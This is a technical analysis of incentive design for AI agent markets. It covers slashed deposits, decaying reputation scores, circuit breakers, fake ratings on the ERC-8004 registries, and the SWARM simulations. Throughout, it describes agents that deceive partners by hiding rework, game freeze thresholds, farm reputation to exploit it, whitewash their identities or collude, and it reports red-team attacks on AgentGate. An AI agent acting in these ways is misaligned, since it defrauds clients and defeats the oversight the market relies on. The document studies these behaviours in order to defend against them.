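| Accuser | Strong, even for outsiders | Strong, unless a failed accusation is expensive |
| Common pool | Only to stop the agent | None for most accusers, but some for whoever controls the pool |
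| Other agents | Some, because each gets a share | Some, because rivals profit from each other's penalties |
| Nobody | Only to stop the agent | None, apart from harming a competitor |

Suppose an off-list payment costs the hospital $400 and the Operator forfeits $1,000. If the hospital receives the full $1,000, it profits by $600 and has a reason to provoke violations, for example by omitting from the list a merchant it still uses. The hospital should therefore receive $400.

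Giving the other $600 to the accuser would encourage outsiders to look for violations. But a guilty Operator could then have a friend accuse it first and pass the reward back. Its real penalty would fall from $1,000 to $400, and the deposit would have to be two and a half times as large to deter it equally. With a reward of $50, the Operator could recover only $50. The remaining $550 could go to an insurance pool, as long as the people who run the pool don't decide the cases. *AgentCity* sends half of all slashed money to its own treasury, which gives whoever controls the treasury a reason to favour finding violations.

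Ethereum destroys most of what it takes in a mass slashing, so nobody profits from that portion. The validator that adds the evidence to a block gets a reward of 1/4096 of the offender's balance, about $34 for 32 ETH at September 2025 prices. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* explains that the reward is small to discourage false reports and spam. Since the Pectra upgrade, the reward has equaled the immediate penalty, so an offender that reports itself in its own block gets that penalty back. It still pays the correlation penalty and the penalties for missed votes.

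In Ethereum, whoever finds evidence of a violation gets nothing unless they also produce the block that includes it. The code provides for a separate reward for the finder, but the block's producer could copy the report and claim that reward too. Eth2 Book says that enough volunteers look for violations anyway, and that one would be sufficient. A market for agents can't count on volunteers, because the evidence may be in private records, such as a hospital's payment log. Often only the victim can find the violation, so the victim needs to gain something by reporting it. If outsiders can find evidence too, the market could let them register a hash of it before revealing it, to prove who found it first.

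Forfeited money can also go to the agents that behaved. In *BE-CTDE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated agents learning to cross a grid without collisions. Three or five of the eight agents in training were saboteurs. A program compared each agent's moves with the recommended ones, flagged the agents that deviated most and took their stakes. Agents with larger balances had more influence on what the group learned. The trained group had fewer collisions when the unflagged agents shared the forfeited money than when the system destroyed it. This held in all 24 test conditions, and the collision rate was 3.8 to 5.4 percentage points lower on average.

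The result isn't evidence about deterrence, because the saboteurs followed fixed routines whatever they lost. Sharing helped because it shifted influence towards the honest agents faster. It also rewarded some of the saboteurs. The program could flag at most two agents per round, so when there were five saboteurs, at least three received a share. These agents couldn't accuse each other, but in a market where agents can, sharing would give every agent a financial incentive to accuse its rivals.

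### When copies of one model fail together

A correlation penalty could help against an Operator that runs many agents under different names. Suppose a market has 1,000 agents with a $25,000 deposit each, and one Operator secretly runs 100 of them and has them all cheat in the same month. A flat 5% penalty would cost it $125,000. Under Ethereum's formula, each of the 100 agents would lose 30% of its deposit, for a total of $750,000, and nobody would have to prove that they had the same Operator.

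But honest Operators' agents can also fail together. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 agents run on the same model, and its supplier ships a faulty update. Each agent makes one off-list payment of $200 before its Operator notices. The payments total $60,000, but the Operators would lose 90% of their deposits, or $6.75 million in total. The squared formula would still take 81%. Ethereum can justify punishing mass contradictions harshly because they threaten the whole network, but that justification doesn't apply to 300 small payments to the wrong merchants.

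A market that verifies owners can avoid this by counting violations per owner. The party with 100 agents would then pay the higher penalty, and each of the 300 independent Operators would pay for one violation. The model's supplier could post its own deposit to cover faults in its updates. A market that doesn't verify owners can't tell the two cases apart, but it could limit the damage to honest Operators by capping the correlation penalty, perhaps at 25% of the deposit. The cap should be high enough that Operators still have a reason to test an update before installing it, or to choose a less common model.

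A correlation penalty also requires judging each agent by its own conduct rather than by comparison with the group. Huang and colleagues flag an agent if its deviation is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the group's average. Bad agents raise the average and the standard deviation, which makes each of them look more normal. Huang and colleagues prove that this test can never flag more than 2 agents out of 8, or 39 out of 128. If half the agents failed together, most would escape, and the count of failures would be too low.

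### How false flags drain honest agents

Even a small rate of false positives can make honest work unprofitable if each one costs the whole deposit. In Huang and colleagues' model, an agent earns a fraction β of its stake in each round without a flag and loses the whole stake in a round with one. Leaving aside any share of other agents' forfeited money, an honest agent breaks even when the probability of a false flag is

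f = β / (1 + β)

They set β at 10%, which gives a limit of about 9.1%. If β is 5%, the limit is about 4.8%. The table shows what an honest agent would earn on average with a $1,000 stake and $50 for each unflagged round.

| False flags per round | Average result per round |
|---|---|
| 1% | Gain of $39.50 |
| 2% | Gain of $29 |
| 4.8% | About zero |
| 6.7% | Loss of $20 |
| 10% | Loss of $55 |

The program in Verifiable Agent Insurance flagged 6.7% of compliant runs. If users challenged every flagged run and each finding cost the Operator the full stake, honest Operators would lose money and leave.

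Bad luck can force out a small firm even when the work is profitable on average, as Huang and colleagues also point out. Suppose a firm has exactly $1,000, is falsely flagged in 2% of rounds, and needs 20 clean rounds to save enough for a second stake. The chance of at least one false flag during those rounds is 33%, so about a third of such firms would be unable to continue.

### Partial and escalating penalties

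Taking only part of the stake for each flag protects honest agents only to the extent that it reduces the penalty in dollars. If a flag costs a share s of the stake, the limit becomes β / (β + s). With β at 5% and s at 10%, an honest agent makes money until false flags reach 33% of rounds, but the penalty falls from $1,000 to $100, which deters much less. Raising the deposit to $10,000 restores the $1,000 penalty, but if the agent still earns $50 a round, the limit returns to 4.8%.

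Escalating penalties do better because an agent that keeps cheating collects flags much faster than an honest one. Suppose an agent with a $1,000 stake loses 5% of it for the first flag in ten rounds, 20% for the second, and the remaining 75% for the third. The program wrongly flags honest agents in 5% of rounds and catches violations 60% of the time.

| | Honest agent | Agent that cheats every round |
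|---|---|---|
| Chance of a third flag within ten rounds | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| Average loss over ten rounds | $46 | $990 |

The honest agent earns about $475 over the same period, so it can easily afford the $46. If it lost its whole stake at the first flag, it would have a 40% chance of losing it within ten rounds.

An Operator can exploit the low first penalty by cheating once on a large scale. If a first violation always costs $50, an Operator that steals $5,000 still gains $4,950. The penalty should therefore rise with the harm as well as with the number of violations. Escalation also needs protection against whitewashing, in which an Operator returns under a new identity to reset its violation count.

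The calculation also assumes that false flags are independent, but often they won't be. If one hospital's buyer always approves new merchants by chat instead of clicking the button, the program may flag the same honest agent three times in a week for the same reason. Before the third penalty, a person should check whether the earlier findings were correct and whether they share a cause. The check costs about $4, far less than wrongly taking the last $750.

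## Building a reputation score that decays

Forfeiting a deposit costs an Operator money once, whereas a low reputation score means it gets less work for as long as the score stays low. The designer has to choose how quickly old conduct stops counting. If the score decays slowly, a reliable agent can turn bad and keep its good reputation, but with fast decay a bad agent can wait until its record is clean.

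### Three ways to fade a record

The simplest rule multiplies the score *r* by a factor λ at the end of each period and then adds the points the agent earned during that period:

r ← λ · r + new points

An agent that earns nothing loses half its score after ln(0.5) / ln(λ) periods. Aiersilan and Savitt used a λ of 0.85 in their strictest scenario and also tried 0.70.

| λ | Periods until the score halves | Periods until 90 falls to 70 |
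|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.85 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.70 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

Because small changes in λ matter so much, it is easier to choose the half-life H first and then calculate λ as 0.5^(1/H). A half-life of 26 weeks gives a weekly λ of 0.974.

This rule measures activity as much as quality. At a λ of 0.95, an agent that earns ten points every week settles at a score of 200, and an equally careful agent that earns one point a week settles at 20. A small hospital's agent could score a tenth as high as a large hospital's just because it places fewer orders.

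An exponential moving average avoids this by mixing the old score with the latest rating, *s*:

r ← λ · r + (1 − λ) · s

The score now stays on the same scale as the ratings. With a λ of 0.95, the purchasing agent's score of 90 falls to 85.5 after one rating of zero, and five zeros in a row push it below 70, the minimum for hospital contracts. But a single rating of 100 then lifts it back to 71. The market could require a score of 80 for readmission, which would take nine perfect ratings. An idle agent keeps its score, because nothing changes until a new rating arrives. Gatta and colleagues use the same rule, but their λ is the weight on the new rating, so a λ of 0.95 here is 0.05 in their notation.

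Neither rule records how much evidence supports a score. The beta reputation system, from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, does so by keeping separate counts of good outcomes, *g*, and bad ones, *b*. With forgetting, both counts shrink by λ each period before the new outcomes go in, and the score is

(g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

Johnson uses this formula for his knowledge base, but without forgetting. ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) point out that this version assumes an agent's probability of success never changes. That is a poor assumption for software, since the Operator can change the agent's model overnight.

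Suppose an agent has 90 good outcomes and 10 bad ones, for a score of 0.89, and then does nothing for fourteen periods at a λ of 0.95. The score falls only to 0.88, but the counts fall to about 44 and 5. A market that requires a combined count of at least 50 would not accept the agent until it had done more work.

### How much the score should remember

The main argument for forgetting old outcomes is that a good record can hide current misconduct. Suppose an agent with 1,000 good outcomes starts cheating every client, and the market withdraws valuable contracts once its beta score falls below 0.9. The table applies λ after every outcome. Its last column is for an honest agent whose clients complain about 5% of its jobs at random.

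| λ per outcome | Clients cheated before the score falls below 0.9 | Share of the time the honest agent is below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 111 | Almost none |
| 0.99 | 10 | About 1% |
| 0.95 | 2 | About a third |

With a λ of 0.95, the cheat is caught almost immediately, but the score reflects only about twenty recent outcomes, so an honest agent can lose its contracts after two complaints close together. A λ of 0.99 is the best of the three here. If each theft were large, it would catch the cheat too slowly, and the market should then limit the size of contracts instead of lowering λ further.

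Game theory gives another reason to distrust old records. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that when customers see only noisy signs of how a firm behaves, the firm cannot keep a reputation forever for conduct that goes against its own interests. A trusted firm can cut corners now and then because customers blame the bad results on luck, but they eventually work out from the results what it is doing. The theorem concerns the very long run, so a designer can't use it to choose λ.

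### Waiting out a bad record

Bad marks fade as well as good ones. Suppose a market starts newcomers at zero, subtracts points for violations, and bars any agent below −5. An agent at −20 gets back to −5 after two half-lives, which takes 27 weeks with a weekly λ of 0.95 but only about four with a λ of 0.70. A designer who picks 0.70 to stop agents relying on old good behavior is also being very lenient with offenders, because their Operators only have to leave them switched off for a month. The beta score has the same problem, since an idle agent with three good outcomes and nine bad ones drifts from 0.29 towards 0.5, the score of a newcomer.

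One remedy is to let bad outcomes fade more slowly than good ones. Suppose we reduce the weight of each outcome every week, multiplying it by 0.85 for good outcomes and 0.95 for bad ones.

| Agent | Both fade at 0.85 | Bad outcomes fade at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Offender with 3 good and 9 bad outcomes, after ten idle weeks | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Honest agent with ten ratings a week, 5% of them bad | 0.94 | 0.85 |
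| The same honest agent after ten idle weeks | 0.89 | 0.66 |

Waiting no longer helps the offender, whose score falls at first and takes about 35 weeks to return to 0.29. But the rule also lowers the honest agent's score, because occasional complaints against it accumulate while the credit for its good work fades. The market would have to lower its minimum score to match, and an agent that was idle for ten weeks would still look much worse than it was.

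*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking one agent's identities on several blockchains, keeps a deduction for slashing on the agent's record even if the agent removes the link to the blockchain where the slashing happened, but counts good ratings only while the link is active. Permanent deductions are safe only if the findings behind them are reliable. Verifiable Agent Insurance has a 6.7% false-positive rate, so an honest agent would collect 67 wrongful deductions in 1,000 runs if users challenged every flag.

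It may be better to keep confirmed violations out of the average and reduce their weight as the agent completes clean work, rather than as time passes. For example, a violation's weight could halve after the agent completes 200 orders of normal size, but never in less than six months. An Operator then couldn't clear the record by switching the agent off and waiting, or by completing 200 tiny orders in an afternoon.

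### Building trust and spending it

A reputation score with a short memory also lets an agent cheat repeatedly under one name. *Limited Records and Reputation Bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) analyses a market where customers see only a seller's most recent actions. An opportunistic seller behaves well until customers can no longer see its last offence, exploits the trust it has regained, and starts again.

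Whether the cycle pays depends on the length of the record. Suppose an agent with a clean record earns $50 a job, or can steal $500 once. After a theft it gets only small jobs, worth $10 each, until its last N jobs are clean. Honest work earns $50 a job, and the cycle earns an average of

(10N + 500) / (N + 1)

The agent earns about $55 a job from the cycle if customers see ten jobs, which beats honesty, but only $33 if they see twenty. The break-even point is just over eleven jobs, or almost 24 if the agent can steal $1,000. Scores for large contracts therefore need to reflect a longer history. A market could calculate two scores from the same ratings and use a longer half-life for the large contracts.

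Hazard and Singh (2009) compare reputation systems by how each reacts to an agent that tries to maximise its own gain. A designer can run a similar test before launch by giving a program the scoring rule and letting it choose when to cheat. A rule that looks sensible against agents that are always good or always bad may do poorly against one that alternates between good and bad behaviour.

Evidence from human sellers fits parts of this theory. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) followed eBay sellers over time. When a seller received its first negative rating, its weekly sales growth fell from 5% to -8%. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster and had much less effect. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

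The last finding is consistent with some sellers exploiting their good reputation before they quit, although a seller losing interest in the business would also neglect its customers. The small effect of later ratings suggests that a seller with a damaged record has less reason to protect it. The study doesn't compare different rates of decay. Software that can change its name in seconds may also respond less to a first bad rating than these sellers did.

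### When a good reputation makes theft more tempting

A good reputation brings in business, so an agent has more to lose by cheating. Clients also entrust more money to an agent with a good reputation, so there is more to steal. Gatta and colleagues model both effects. Each agent has an average rating, F, and a measure of how much recent evidence supports it, M, both between 0 and 1. Business grows with both and is zero if either is zero. In their numerical work it is the square root of F × M, so an agent with perfect ratings but an M of 0.01 gets a tenth of the maximum.

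Whether the agent works honestly or cheats in a given period depends on these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Money that clients entrust to the agent in the period | $1,000 |
| θ | Share of that money the agent can take | 0.5 |
| f | Fee for honest work, per dollar handled | 0.05 |
| κS | Stake lost by cheating, per dollar handled | To be calculated |
| a | Cost of locking up one dollar of stake for one period | 0.02 |
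| κR | Fixed cost of getting back into business after cheating | $50 |

Cheating brings in (θ − κS)v − κR. Honest work brings in (f − aκS)v, before the cost of any effort. Subtracting one from the other, cheating pays more in the current period if

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR > 0

With no stake, the agent in the example gains $400 more by cheating than by working. This advantage disappears when κS reaches 0.4 / 0.98, or about 41% of volume. With a stake of $408, an agent that cheats takes $500, loses its stake and pays $50 to start again, which leaves it with $42. An honest agent is also left with $42 after paying $8 to fund its stake. If honest work also costs $20 in effort, the stake has to rise to about 43% of volume.

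An agent needs a larger stake as it handles more money. An agent that handles only $100 needs no stake, because the $50 cost of starting again exceeds the extra $45 it could gain. At $10,000, that $50 hardly matters, and the stake has to be about 45% of volume.

The model assumes that a cheat always loses its stake. If the verifier catches only half of all thefts and nothing else changes, the agent in the example needs a stake of 83% of volume. If it catches a fifth, the stake has to be 222% of volume, and locking up that much would use $44 of the $50 fee. The model only covers stakes smaller than the sum an agent can steal, so a 222% stake is outside its range.

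The agent also cares about future income. Let β be the value today of a dollar earned in the next period, which is closer to 1 when clients arrive more often. When scores change very slowly, a growing reputation makes cheating more attractive if

(θ − κS)(1 − β) − f + aκS > 0

Without a stake, an agent becomes more dangerous as its reputation grows if the share it can steal exceeds f / (1 − β), the value of earning the fee on the same business forever. In the example, the agent can steal 50 cents of each dollar of business. At a β of 0.95, the fees on that dollar are worth $1, so a better reputation gives the agent more reason to stay honest. At 0.85, the fees are worth only 33 cents, so a better reputation gives it more reason to steal.

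A costly stake can weaken this discipline if *a* is larger than 1 − β. For a very patient agent with a β of 0.99 and an *a* of 0.02, locking up a dollar costs two cents every period, or $2 in today's money, whereas cheating would cost it that dollar once. Each extra dollar of stake then makes honesty less attractive compared with cheating, at least for an agent with much more business than a newcomer. But when scores change very slowly, a larger stake never makes an honest agent switch to cheating as long as *a* is below the fee.

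Gatta and colleagues prove that, with the value of future business held fixed, cheating is more attractive when the agent keeps more of its reputation afterwards. In their simulations, cutting a cheat's reputation to almost nothing generally reduced the number of situations in which cheating was worthwhile. A moving average alone can't cut a score that sharply. One rating of zero only takes the purchasing agent from 90 to 85.5, so a confirmed theft should reset the score outright.

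In the model, agents that always stay honest put in less effort as their average rating rises and more as their record gets longer. Larger stakes reduce effort because they make extra business less profitable. Gatta and colleagues therefore advise setting the stake no higher than needed to prevent cheating.

The formula for future income is accurate when each new rating has a weight of 0.001, but at a weight of 0.1 it differs noticeably from the full numerical solution. A moving average with a λ of 0.95 gives each new rating a weight of 0.05, so the formula gives only a rough estimate in that case. The model also doesn't account for reviewers who lie.

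### Who is rating the agents on ERC-8004

ERC-8004's public registries show how much that omission matters. They went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on BNB Smart Chain and Base, where transactions cost less. The identity registry gives each agent a token that its owner can sell. Ratings attach to the agent's identifier, so whoever buys the token also gets the agent's reputation. A validation registry for independent checks of agents' work had not gone live on these networks by mid-May.

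In their original draft of the *ERC-8004* standard, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) expected outside services to do most of the scoring. The reputation registry offers only a plain average of the ratings from reviewers the caller selects. The average has no decay, so a rating from January counts as much as one from yesterday.

In the draft, an agent had to authorise a client before the client could rate it. In the deployed version, anyone can rate an agent except its owner and approved operators, and reviewers don't have to show that they bought anything. The draft rule would have kept out hostile strangers, but a dishonest agent could have authorised its own fake clients.

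Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all the registrations and ratings on the three networks up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
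| Ratings that declare no payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers by tracing who first sent money to each reviewer's wallet and grouping wallets with a common source. This evidence is only suggestive, because strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange could end up in one group, and so could the wallets of a company that honestly tests agents. It also doesn't show whether an Operator bought its ratings or wrote them itself. But the largest groups rated long lists of agents with the same few scores and labels, which looks automated.

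Payment records support the same conclusion and don't depend on the grouping. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of transfer that x402 uses for payments in USDC, a digital dollar. The rest, who wrote 94.9% of the ratings, could still have paid in some other way.

Fake ratings didn't always raise an agent's score. Among agents that also had ratings from unflagged reviewers, ratings from flagged reviewers raised the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points but lowered the median BNB Smart Chain agent's by 9. Reviewers also don't seem to correct their ratings. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains 980 ratings from 197 addresses, and no reviewer had withdrawn one.

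Changing a score is cheap because the summary is a plain average. Ten ratings of 100, which cost about three cents on Base, would raise an agent with 20 ratings from an average of 85 to 90. A single rating of 190 would have the same effect, since the registry accepts numbers above 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

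So far there has been little to steal. Xiong and colleagues could trace only 70 cents in payments received by the median agent on Base. That is 259 times the cost of manipulating the agent's score, but still too little to justify much effort by a fraudster. They did not test whether fake ratings had caused anyone to lose money.

Decay alone would not solve this problem and could make it worse. A fraudster can easily offset the decay by posting 20 fake ratings a week on Base, which costs $2.81 a year, but the score of an honest agent with one customer a month would fall.

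### Making ratings harder to fake

A median is harder to move than an average, because an attacker has to supply about half of the ratings. Xiong and colleagues recommend using one. They also recommend a fixed range for scores and a limit on each reviewer's influence, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. But outvoting 20 honest ratings would still cost only about five cents if new wallets are free. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) finds that some people use many wallets to register one agent each, while others register many agents from one wallet. A limit per wallet doesn't stop the first group, and proof that the owner is a real person doesn't stop the second, so a market needs a limit per owner.

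Weighting each rating by the amount paid makes faking a reputation more expensive only if the faker loses part of each payment. An Operator can send $1,000 to its own agent from another wallet, post a perfect rating and lose only the network fee. If the market keeps 2% of every payment, the same trick costs $20, and matching the reputation of an honest agent with $50,000 of real trade costs $1,000. A contract needs some other protection if a thief could gain more than that from it.

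*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) replaces the score with limits on how much each agent will risk on another. Suppose a hospital will risk $500 on a distributor it knows, and the distributor will risk $200 on a new glove supplier. The hospital can then pay the supplier up to $200 through that chain. A smart contract reserves the amount on both links when the payment goes out. Good or neutral feedback releases it, and bad feedback uses it up permanently. If the supplier creates 10,000 fake customers to vouch for it, the hospital's limit stays at $200, because nobody the hospital trusts has vouched for those customers.

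In tests on a network built from Ethereum transactions, losses stayed within these limits with up to 10,000 fake identities. Approving a common payment cost $0.04 to $0.21, which is reasonable when buying a box of gloves but too much for a data request worth a few cents.

A hostile buyer could use false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents, so a buyer gains capacity only by paying honest sellers and giving them good feedback. If chains can have at most four links, an attacker can destroy at most $3 of trust between honest agents for every dollar it has paid. The design depends on a group of starting agents assumed to be honest, and a new seller pays one of them for its first link. Somebody has to choose that group, which makes the market less open than ERC-8004.

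Halborn, a blockchain security company that sells advice on such systems, recommends separate scores for different kinds of work. Five thousand successful data lookups are little evidence that an agent can buy surgical supplies. But separate scores each rest on fewer ratings, and decay reduces that evidence further. Until a market has enough ratings for a specific task, it could use the agent's overall record and limit the agent to low-value contracts. It would also have to standardise the labels and scales. On ERC-8004, the label "review" is used for some scores out of 5 and others out of 100.

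Halborn also recommends decay to limit how long a thief can use a stolen identity. But with a weekly λ of 0.95, a stolen score of 90 stays above 70 for almost five weeks, while a thief needs only minutes. Resetting the score whenever an agent's token is transferred would help more against people who buy good reputations, but it would not help against someone who steals the owner's password without transferring the token.

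Halborn also suggests that anyone who vouches for an agent should lock up money in proportion to the score. By Becker's condition, if the agent can steal $400 and a verifier catches half of such thefts, its endorsers need $800 at stake between them to make colluding with it unprofitable. If there is a 2% chance of a finding that costs them the whole stake, honest endorsers lose $16 on average, and they will charge the agent to cover it.

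Endorsements, like ratings, can go stale. *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (Chaffer, 2025), a purely theoretical paper, suggests that staked tokens should gradually lose their influence if their holder stops contributing. Similarly, an endorsement made in January could lapse in July unless the endorser renews it. It should lapse sooner if the agent switches to a new version of its model, because the endorser vouched for the old one.

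## Testing the three levers together

A deposit, a reputation score and a circuit breaker affect one another, because each changes how much an Operator has to lose. Let V be the profit an Operator expects from future business, and suppose it loses all of that if a verifier finds that its agent cheated. As before, D is the deposit, s the share that a violation forfeits, G the gain from cheating and p the probability of having to pay. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

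p × (s × D + V) ≥ G

### How each lever changes the others

Suppose an Operator could steal $4,000 and has a 50% chance of being penalized, in which case it would forfeit its whole deposit. To deter the theft, it must stand to lose at least $8,000. A newcomer with no record has to deposit the full $8,000, but an Operator whose reputation will bring in $6,000 of profit needs to deposit only $2,000. This discount is unsafe if clients also entrust more money to the established agent, as they do in Gatta and colleagues' model. If the agent could steal $8,000 instead of $4,000, the deposit would have to rise to $10,000.

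The bidding rule in *AgentCity* gives an idea of what a score is worth. An agent that fits a job perfectly is ranked by

0.6 × reputation + 0.4 × (1 − price / budget)

An agent with a reputation of 0.9 that bids $80 on a $100 job scores 0.62. If its reputation falls to 0.7, it has to bid $50 to get the same score, so the lost reputation costs it $30 a job.

Some systems don't connect deposits to reputation. *The Loop* (Selfradiance, 2026) describes AgentGate, which makes an agent lock up a bond before any high-impact action and slashes the bond if the outcome is bad. In March 2026, nine AI agents ran 97 attacks on it. One team completed 48 clean bonds to build a reputation but gained nothing, because a new identity could post bonds of the same size. This is a pseudonymous account of a single system, but any designer can check for the same gap. A market that closes the gap should base the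 discount on the value of past work as well as the number of jobs, so that an agent can't earn it with 48 trivial jobs.

Freezes reduce V, the established agent's expected profit. If false alarms keep the agent frozen half the time, V falls from $6,000 to $3,000. With a $2,000 deposit, the Operator then has $5,000 to lose instead of $8,000, and cheating becomes profitable. An oversensitive breaker can therefore weaken deterrence even while it blocks violations.

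The danger is greatest just after a long freeze during which the agent's score kept decaying. The agent's record no longer attracts good contracts, so V may be close to zero and only the $2,000 deposit deters its Operator. The market could pause decay during a freeze. It could also limit the returning agent to $1,000 of clients' money, the most that the deposit protects if the Operator has a 50% chance of losing it.

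### One false finding, three penalties

Suppose the hospital's buyer approves a new glove supplier in a chat message, so the supplier never reaches the structured list of merchants. On Monday the purchasing agent pays this supplier three times within an hour. The Operator has a $5,000 deposit and makes $100 a day from the agent, $80 of it from hospital contracts.

| Day | What happens | Cost to the Operator |
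|---|---|---|
| Monday | The breaker trips, and the freeze lasts until the verifier rules on Thursday | $400 over four days |
| Thursday | The verifier's program finds a violation, and the Operator forfeits 20% of its deposit | $1,000 |
| Thursday | The finding cuts the agent's score from 90 to 60, below the 70 that hospital contracts require | $3,360 over six weeks |

The recovery takes six weeks because the score moves only 5% of the way towards 100 with each perfect weekly rating. The total cost of a false positive is $4,760, so a designer who counts only the forfeited deposit underestimates it almost fivefold.

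A cheat that was about to leave the market would lose only the $1,000, because it has no use for the score or the contracts. Combined penalties are therefore hardest on Operators that intend to stay. They can also make the penalty for the next mistake harsher. For example, *AgentCity* allows agents with a high reputation more freezes before it applies stronger sanctions, and an agent whose reputation has just been cut may have lost that allowance.

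A suspicion is enough for the freeze and the forfeiture requires a finding, but the market should wait to cut the score until the time for an appeal has passed. In the meantime, it could mark the finding as pending. A successful appeal should reverse everything at once. If the Operator wins after two weeks and gets back both its $1,000 and its old score, its loss falls from $4,760 to $1,520. If the market refunds the money but leaves the score at 60, the Operator still loses $3,760.

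### How the SWARM simulations work

SWARM, the simulator in which Aiersilan and Savitt define all three levers, rates each interaction between two agents on four signals. Progress on the task has a weight of 0.4. The amount of rework, the number of rejections or misused tools, and the change in the partner's engagement have a weight of 0.2 each. The weighted total, v, runs from −1 to 1, and the simulator converts it into a probability that the interaction was beneficial:

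probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v))

The harm score is 1 minus this probability, and toxicity is the average harm score over accepted interactions. If an agent makes task progress of 0.8 with no rework, rejections or change in engagement, v is 0.72 and the harm score is 0.19. One round of rework raises the harm score to 0.29. The formula keeps every harm score between 0.12 and 0.88, so toxicity is above zero even in a perfect market.

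The agents follow fixed scripts:

- Honest agents make good progress with little rework.
- Opportunists put in less effort, and their results vary more.
- Deceptive agents achieve almost nothing but keep their partners engaged and hide the need for rework.
- Adversarial agents try to cause as much harm as possible. An adaptive version behaves well briefly after a freeze and then starts again.
- Cautious agents deal only with partners that have clean histories, and some of them copy how a partner treated them.
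- Threshold dancers aim for a score just on the permitted side of the freeze limit.

Aiersilan and Savitt ran seven scenarios, each for 20 rounds of 15 steps. They repeated each scenario with five seeds, the numbers that determine a simulation's random choices.

| Scenario | Agents | Freeze threshold | Decay factor λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 honest, 1 opportunistic, 1 deceptive | None | 1.00 |
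| Strict governance | 3 honest, 2 opportunistic, 1 deceptive, 1 adversarial | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Adaptive governance | 4 honest, 2 opportunistic, 1 adversarial | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Red team | 4 honest, 2 adversarial, 2 adaptive adversarial | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Misalignment | 4 honest, 2 opportunistic, 2 adversarial, 1 deceptive, 1 cautious | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Threshold dancer | 2 honest, 3 cautious, 3 threshold dancers | 0.80 | 0.95 |
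| Collusion | 3 honest, 2 opportunistic, 3 adversarial | 0.60 | 0.95 |

All but the baseline also taxed transactions, and most included random audits.

### What strict governance cost

The paper's main result is that strict governance cut welfare by 40%, from 181 to 109, while toxicity stayed at 0.300. But the two scenarios also have different populations. Honest agents make up 60% of the baseline population and 43% of the strict one, which also contains an adversarial agent. Keeping toxicity at 0.300 with a worse population could mean the levers worked.

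The payoffs differ too. An interaction with a 70% chance of being beneficial creates 1.1 units of value in the baseline and 1.3 in the strict scenario. The strict scenario also has two more agents. Both differences should raise its total welfare, so the rules may have reduced welfare by more than 40%, although its worse population probably accounts for some of the loss.

The sweeps give a fairer comparison because Aiersilan and Savitt changed one setting at a time. The freeze sweep appears to use the strict scenario, because its results at a threshold of 0.35 match that scenario's. The decay sweep probably does too. It skips the strict scenario's λ of 0.85, but its results at 0.80 and 0.90 lie on either side of that scenario's results.

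| Freeze threshold | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

Lowering the circuit breaker's threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 reduced toxicity by 8% and welfare by 26%. The fall in toxicity is almost three times the typical spread between runs, so it is unlikely to be chance. The 8% figure understates the effect, because even a market made up entirely of honest agents would have a toxicity of about 0.26, their average harm score. The tighter breaker closed about two-fifths of the gap between the starting toxicity, 0.327, and this 0.26 level.

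The scripts suggest that 0.35 did best because it falls between the scores of honest agents and those of opportunists. A threshold of 0.20 is below the honest average, so it freezes honest agents too. By the simulator's formula, an opportunist that makes typical progress and needs one round of rework scores about 0.36, just above the 0.35 threshold. A threshold of 0.50 lets most opportunists continue. A real market would have different scores and a different best threshold.

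The sweep doesn't include a run without a breaker, and the run at a threshold of 0.80 may not be equivalent to having no breaker. The results at 0.65 and 0.80 are identical, which could mean the breaker never tripped at either threshold, or that it froze the same adversarial agent at both.

### Harm that the welfare figure leaves out

Welfare in SWARM is the total payoff of the agents. Harm to others reduces it only if a setting subtracts that harm from the payoffs of the agents who cause it, and the strict scenario doesn't appear to use this setting. High welfare can therefore be misleading. According to the SWARM project page, populations with only 20% honest agents had 55% higher welfare than fully honest ones because of how the simulation accounts for harm. This advantage disappeared when agents had to bear at least half of the harm.

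The tighter breaker could turn out to be better once harm to others is counted. Using the strict scenario's values, an average interaction at a toxicity of 0.327 creates 1.19 units of value for the agents and 0.98 units of harm to others, a net gain of 0.21. At a toxicity of 0.300, the net gain is 0.40. Society would therefore be better off with the tighter threshold unless it eliminated almost half of all interactions. The 26% fall in welfare suggests that it eliminated fewer, though taxes and reputation also affect the welfare figure.

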